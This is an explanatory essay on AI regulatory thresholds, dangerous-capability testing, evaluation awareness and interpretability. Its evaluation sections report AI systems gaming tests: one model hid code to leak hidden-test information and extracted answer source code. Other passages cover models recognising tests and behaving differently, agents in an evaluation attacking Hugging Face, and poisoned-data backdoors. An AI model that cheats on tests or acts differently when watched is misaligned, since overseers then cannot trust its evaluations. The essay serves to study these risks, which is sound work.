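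A hundredfold increase in inference compute is inexpensive for a single user. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. A hundred times that is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 700 million times less than the EU's training threshold. Someone with one harmful task in mind would hardly notice the extra cost, although a company serving millions of customers would.

Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists three other ways to produce a capable model below the compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. Another is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student". The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student could be nearly as capable and still stay under 10²⁵ FLOP.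 It adds that the tactic may fail in Europe, where regulators can also classify models by benchmarks and other indicators.

Cheaper training also makes a compute threshold harder to set. More efficient algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also bring that ability within reach of smaller developers, so a lower threshold would burden startups and academics. Falling chip prices add to that burden. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of the compute available per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. More people can therefore afford to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though the model is no more dangerous than before.

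*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds make matters worse by giving developers another reason to economise on compute. The effect is probably small, because compute is expensive and developers already want to save it.

Legislators keep using compute thresholds mainly because they are convenient. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes their place in law to how easily they can flag potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly. Ansari, who is much more concerned about inference, also keeps them as a preliminary screen. Developments since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's argument against relying on compute alone, but the practical reasons for starting with it remain. A very large training run still shows that a company has the money and equipment to build advanced models,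 though it is a less reliable sign than it used to be of which of those models is dangerous.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the amount of training compute for improvements in methods. If a developer doubles its training operations and also halves the operations needed for a given result, its effective compute rises fourfold. The figure is always relative to a reference model and a chosen measure of performance, such as GPT-4's loss on a test set.

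The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. If raw compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods make it twice as effective, effective compute grows eightfold, and the compute rule requires a test about every eight months.

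The policy paired the testing interval with a safety buffer. Its tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval so that a model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would trigger it at the next, when it would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

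In practice, Anthropic couldn't calibrate the buffer. In its October 2024 compliance review (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Version 2.0 of the policy kept a fourfold increase as its definition of a notably more capable model.

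Effective compute is also hard for outsiders to check. There is no agreed performance measure, and a developer may have to reveal trade secrets to prove how efficient its methods are. Effective compute based on loss is little better than ordinary compute as an indicator of danger, and if the measure is a benchmark, a developer can pick a favorable one. Heim and Koessler therefore advised against using effective compute in regulation, but thought companies could use it internally to decide which partly trained versions of a model to test.

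### Measured capability

Capability thresholds are the most closely tied to the harms people worry about. A policy might require stricter safeguards once a model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, however the developer trained it. The safeguards would apply whether that capability came from efficient algorithms, better data or long reasoning, provided the testers use these methods when they evaluate the model.

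The drawback is that it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A poor result may mean that the model cannot do the task, that the testers used weak prompts, or that the model performed below its ability. A developer also has a financial reason not to look too hard for abilities that would trigger stricter requirements. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of having underestimated its models to be low. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

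By February 2026 the difficulty had moved to interpreting the results. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not rely on that judgement alone. A threshold that works while models are far below it can become hard to assess as they get close, which is when a developer most needs a clear answer.

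The wording of a capability threshold can also be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the first. The two could differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. The May 2026 revision, the eighth version in less than three years, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Some of these revisions correct real mistakes, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also loosen them, while nobody can revise a count of arithmetic operations in the same way.

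### Pachocki's proposal to use log-perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that AI companies adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), a news report, notes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. In OpenAI's post on its pretraining, Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from models getting better at prediction. A measure of prediction should therefore stay informative after today's benchmarks are obsolete, no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

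Log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, raising e to the power of minus the score turns it back into a probability. For GPT-3.5, e^(−0.99) is about 0.37, so the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average. (This is a geometric mean, which very low probabilities pull down sharply.)

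| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Model in use when mathematical results surged | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

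Pachocki does not state the base of the logarithms. With base 2, the probabilities would be about 50%, 53%, 59% and 62%, but the order and the argument would be the same. The scores can't be compared with the losses of around 1.9 that the Chinchilla formula predicts, because OpenAI measured them on its internal codebase, and code is generally more predictable than ordinary prose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code held out of training, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

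Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring chains of thought. He also wants shared rules for evaluating models in the 0.68–0.70 window before anyone starts using them. He set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

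He names four weaknesses himself. The first is that companies test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, add to this problem. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the model averages a loss of 0.90 per token, while a second model's tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 tokens and that model averages 1.00. Both models have a total loss of 900, so they predicted the file equally well, but the second has the worse score. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, corrects for this by dividing the total loss by a common number of tokens. The choice of text still affects the score. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do well on OpenAI's code whatever its other abilities, and a developer that wanted to look less advanced could choose a text its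 model predicts badly.

Pachocki's second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct predictions, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 51% on all ten predictions. It is right every time, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 90% on nine predictions and 5% on the tenth. It gets one wrong, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.39. This matters less for a trigger than for a quality rating, since a trigger only has to signal that new abilities are likely.

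A bigger problem with using the score as a signal is that nobody knows which abilities arrive at which score. Pachocki admits that it was not clear in advance what GPT-4 or its successors would be able to do at their scores. His table of milestones describes one company's models after the fact, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68–0.70.

He also acknowledges that the measure leaves out progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz considers this one of its two obvious faults and points to OpenAI's chart, on which the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though OpenAI developed its reasoning models in that period. A limit that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed GPT-5.2, or come very close to allowing it.

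Pachocki could answer that post-training built on GPT-4's existing ability to use chains of thought productively. On that view, log-perplexity measures a model's potential, which is what an early warning should measure. But nobody in 2023 could have told from a score of 0.91 how great that potential was. The defence also makes the claim hard to test, because any later gain can be credited to the original pretraining.

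The chart may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports a concern that it doesn't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the flat stretch would hide some improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible because the held-out sample is small.

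The last weakness on Pachocki's list is the unknown floor on loss (E in the Chinchilla formula). The same drop in loss matters more as a model approaches the floor, because it closes more of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the gap if the floor were 0.60, but only 19% if it were 0.40. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell how big a step the next window represents.

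Staff at METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, welcomed the proposal for a log-perplexity limit. One of them called it a better basis for limits than compute alone because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. A log-perplexity limit would cover an efficient training run that stays under 10²⁶ FLOP. Mowshowitz suggests that companies first publish scores for their own successive models, where the comparison is most reliable. A sudden fall in one company's scores would be useful to a regulator even if they couldn't be compared with other companies' scores.

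### Combining an early trigger with a later test

Developers need to take some precautions before they can test a model's capabilities. Thieves can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, so a developer has to arrange security before training. Projected compute is the main figure available at that stage, and it is enough to decide whether the developer should notify a regulator, protect the weights and plan its evaluations. During training, the developer can test partly trained versions whenever effective compute rises or loss falls by a set amount. The capability results then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer can relax the early precautions if the model turns out to be harmless.

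This division also saves money. If developers produce 200 models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million, testing all of them would cost $200 million, while testing only the ten trained with the most compute would cost $10 million. But failing to test a dangerous model is worse than paying for an unnecessary test of a harmless one. That favours setting a fairly low compute threshold that triggers only modest duties, and reserving the expensive safeguards for models that show dangerous abilities.

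Even a low compute threshold will miss a small model that gains its most dangerous abilities after pretraining, and so would a threshold based on log-perplexity. Regulators therefore need another way to cover such models, such as a benchmark that takes little compute to run or the Commission's power to subject a model below the threshold to stricter requirements. Developers also have to repeat their tests regularly while a model is in use, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make it more capable without another large training run.

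## How should testing change as models become more capable?

Safeguards that depend on a model's abilities need tests that measure those abilities accurately. As models improve, developers have to test them earlier and on harder tasks, and the results become harder to interpret. A strong model may complete nearly every task in a test, cheat, or recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Its failures may be too rare to appear in testing before release, and developers still can't reliably forecast its abilities from smaller models.

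### The steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, a plausible way an AI model could lead to catastrophic harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. The most common threats in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The developer then has to decide how much help would be too much. Anthropic's policy at the time set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. OpenAI's set it at a model that gave novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. The comparison point matters because a model might be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 but only slightly more helpful than the chatbots people already have.

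Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks such as virology questions, simulated computer networks, or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Each substitute leaves out part of the threat. For example, a model might answer every question about a laboratory procedure and still be unable to guide a beginner through it.

Elicitation means trying to bring out everything the model can do on those tasks. Testers improve the prompts, supply tools, allow several attempts and sometimes fine-tune the model. They also have to get past refusals, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. One solution is to test a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, which left its ability unknown,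 but the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one on its own.

Testers without a helpful-only version of a model, which is one trained not to refuse requests, can count refusals as successes to get an upper limit on the number of tasks the model can complete. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 25, it could have completed between 40 and 65. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison covered full elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do during testing.

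A test result should be a range. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A cautious developer would compare the top of that range with the dangerous level and leave a safety margin for progress before the next test. If time horizons doubled every four months and the developer tested every six months, horizons would grow 2.8-fold between tests. The top of METR's range is 2.2 times its central estimate, so the central estimate would have to be at most about a sixth of the dangerous level, and lower still if the testers had failed to elicit the model's full ability.

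The last step is to decide whether to proceed, add safeguards or wait. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because of its time horizon and partly because there was no risky change in its design, its training incentives or what it could access.

### Testing during training and before internal use

Testing a model just before release is too late for some risks. The model could be stolen before then, and if the developer's staff use it to write code, it may already have access to the company's systems. The OpenAI policy that METR reviewed required safeguards during development for any model at the highest capability level, "Critical", whether or not the company planned to release it. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's review covered when to evaluate models, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

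OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the models' tests and safeguards, reports that Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them. These evaluations test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The models then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI added these steps after agents in one of its own evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the tests also need safeguards.

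Testing during training gives the earliest warning, but low scores are less informative at that stage because a model fresh from pretraining may follow instructions badly. Testers may need to fine-tune it briefly before they can see what it can do. Thorough elicitation also takes time, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024. A developer can reduce the work by running quick automated tests often and the full evaluation only when those scores rise sharply or internal use begins.

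### Measuring how much a model helps people

Researchers can measure a model's "uplift", the help it gives people with a dangerous task, by giving one group access to it and another group none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received goals and a list of materials but no instructions. The assessors did not know who had used a chatbot.

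The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, more of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% in the internet group), and they did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers added an analysis of all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

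The chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Within the chatbot group, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Small gains can also multiply over a sequence of tasks. If a chatbot made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three successive tasks, success at all three would become 2.7 times as likely.

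The trial also can't show how much help later models would give. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through. They had four hours of training in using chatbots and no tools for automating laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Trained biologists might have gained more than these novices because they can spot wrong answers more easily.

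The results appeared six months after the experiment ended, so developers can't use a trial like this to decide whether a particular model is ready for release. It is more useful as a check on cheaper tests. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology questions in 2025, yet they gave novices only modest help in the lab. Developers could repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether that gap is closing. Tracking intermediate steps would help, because even participants who never finish would provide useful data.

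### When models outgrow the tests

A test can't rank two models that both complete almost all of its tasks. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models reached that range in 2026.

In June 2026, cheating made the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, harder to measure, because the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts (METR, 2026). METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

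| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a flaw. Scoring cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

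METR relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This reasoning is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but it could miss a sudden jump in capability, which is when a direct measurement would matter most. Some of the evidence also came from the company under evaluation. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may reduce the problem.

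When a test becomes too easy, developers usually write a harder one, but that can soon become too easy as well. For harmful requests, OpenAI replaced its standard tests with conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It also dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and relied instead on a set introduced with GPT-5.6. Astra, the next major model, scored 99.99% on one part of that set.

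Reporting failure rates can keep a test useful for longer. On another part of the set, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose by less than four points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Replacing tests also makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards, because the tests and grading change. Developers can link old and new scores by running both versions of a test on the same model, as OpenAI did for Astra when it updated some of its alignment evaluations.

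### When models recognise the tests

A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the developer will underestimate the risk. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, mentioning it in the chain of thought, and acting on it. Developers often count mentions because they are easy to find. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these counts as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

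Some leading models now often mention being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than the company's earlier models, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. According to the trade publication Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Such rates depend heavily on the choice of tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would recognise a different one.

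#### Does it grow with model size?

The evidence from open models is weaker than early results suggested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes worked better on larger models, a trend they described as a power law. However, they excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing reports that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

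In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked at more sizes within each family and included Qwen. He scored the probes from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). In Qwen 2.5 the score rose from 0.711 at 500 million parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. He also checked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark and found none.

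A researcher may be able to use a probe to extract information that the model itself can't use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models directly whether conversations came from tests. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting models reason at length made no reliable difference.

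Much of this apparent awareness came from recognising the format. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format independently of the purpose, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, almost exactly what chance would give.

Larger models may rely less on superficial cues, such as formatting, to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) classified the reasons that small open models gave for calling something a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking text. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while about 35% concerned memorised benchmarks or reasoning about the situation. If the trend continues, changing a test's layout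 will do less to disguise it from larger models. But the comparison covers only a few models, all much smaller than the leading systems.

#### Attempts to correct for it

One remedy is to tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model that produces a specific marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a sentence to the model's instructions that said it was not being evaluated reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. Telling the model that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a model can be evaluated while in use.

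Such a sentence can also change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models, which complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 12.2% when they added a sentence describing the situation as real, and to 13.2% when they added one stating that a grader would assess the answer. A tester who adds a sentence to make a test seem real may therefore get a safer-looking result because of the sentence alone.

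Researchers have also tried steering, which adds or removes a pattern in the model's activations while it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic found that doing the same to Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on most other tests, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look slightly safer than it is. Another explanation, which Anthropic suggests, is that the model may spot misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

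Steering reduced Opus 4.6's mentions of being tested more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness. Its effect also varies across models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used steering to make models mention tests more often. The rating for such mentions rose by about 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only about 0.2 in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Stronger steering can damage a model's general performance, which makes the results hard to interpret. In the marker experiment, simple prompts worked better than steering.

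Developers can also make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than results from invented dilemmas, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and the company cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

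METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Behavioural tests before release can't rule that out, so researchers also look for evidence inside the model.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a realistic test that a model doesn't recognise can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with the clean result at 95% confidence:

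p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, so a service that handles a million similar requests a day could have 300 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones.

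Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each trial. A request that fails to produce a harmful answer once may still do so occasionally if someone repeats it. The researchers estimate how often, and call this the request's elicitation probability. Some requests have much higher probabilities than others, and the worst of them account for much of the risk. The method forecasts how bad the worst request will be when there are many more of them:

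1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, from the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a request that bad is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

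The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. It means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

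Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a normal distribution. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where its forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

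The largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot can receive billions of requests a day. The experiments also assumed that future requests would be like those in the test, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. The method would also probably miss a backdoor from poisoned training data, because requests without the trigger don't reveal it, no matter how many the developer tests. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real requests once a model is in use, which would help if users' requests change.

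### Predicting abilities before training

Testers could prepare better if they knew before training what a model would be able to do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which appear suddenly in larger models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these are hard to forecast because smaller models all perform about equally badly, which leaves no trend to extend. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how the abilities are scored, as with GPT-3's apparent leap in arithmetic.

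Testing only whether a model completes a dangerous task could hide its progress. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 0.5% of attacks. At 95% per step it will complete 8%, and at 99% about 60%. Scoring the individual steps would give a developer some warning.

Changing how a task is scored does not always reveal a trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that some abilities still appear abruptly under other measures. On the inverse scaling tasks where performance fell and then recovered as models grew, a curve fitted to the small models would have predicted further decline.

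Small models help developers with routine choices, such as which mix of training data to use. But *Signal and Noise* (2025) cautions that small experiments are not always reliable, partly because models score no better than chance on some benchmarks until they are trained with a lot of compute. Post-training adds more uncertainty, since two models with similar training compute can end up with very different abilities.

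*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this variation by estimating what the best models, rather than average ones, achieve at a given level of compute. This is more useful for safety planning because developers need to prepare for an unusually capable model. The estimate is based on existing models, so models trained with a new post-training method could exceed it.

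Reliably predicting specific abilities was still an unsolved problem in January 2026, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding which tests to prepare than for deciding which to skip. Testing partly trained versions of the large model gives a better basis for prediction than testing small trial models. Halfway through a training run, a developer has to extrapolate over only a twofold increase in compute, but from a small trial model the increase may be a hundredfold or more.

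## Can developers still see what a larger model is doing?

Besides running behavioural tests, developers can examine the numbers a model computes internally, which interpretability researchers study, and its chain of thought, which anyone can read. Interpretability has advanced quickly since 2024 but still explains only a small part of what large models do. The chain of thought is much easier to use, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had become less revealing in the company's newest model.

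### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far, and units called neurons help to update the list for the next layer. A developer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons are typically "polysemantic", meaning that a single neuron performs several functions that seem unrelated. A developer therefore can't rely on finding one neuron for deception and checking when it is active.

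Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons (a "direction" in the space of activations), and the combinations overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and stores three concepts: bridges as (1, 0), French as (−0.5, 0.87) and sarcasm as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three. Its reading of −0.5 could mean French or sarcasm, and distinguishing them requires the second neuron's reading.

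### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to recover the individual concepts from the overlapping activations. Researchers train it on activations recorded while the model reads a large body of text. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder calculates a strength fᵢ for each of a very large number of possible "features", and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training sets the values of w, b, c and d to make this loss as small as possible (written here for directions of length 1):

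loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its strength.

In the tiny model, suppose a sentence about bridges puts the two neurons at (2, 0). An encoder whose weights match the three directions gives bridges a strength of 2 and French and sarcasm −1 each, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), so the error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.20. Strengths of 3 for bridges, 1 for French and 1 for sarcasm would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. But the loss would be 0.50, so training favours the explanation with one concept.

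The penalty also teaches the autoencoder to understate every feature. If it gives bridges a value of 1.95 instead of 2, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the total is slightly lower. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each token.

Training does not assign meanings to features, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then test the label by turning the feature up or down inside the model and observing what changes.

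### Scaling the method to commercial models

Early work applying autoencoders to language models used small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on the models companies sell. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model. One of the features they found responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, deception, sycophancy and the production of biological weapons.

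Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into features that represent deception, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. It needs to do so to summarise a spy novel, for instance. Such a feature is evidence of a problem only if, for example, it is active when the model reports on its own work and changing it alters the report.

A month later Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Many features in large autoencoders are "dead", which both groups defined as inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens.

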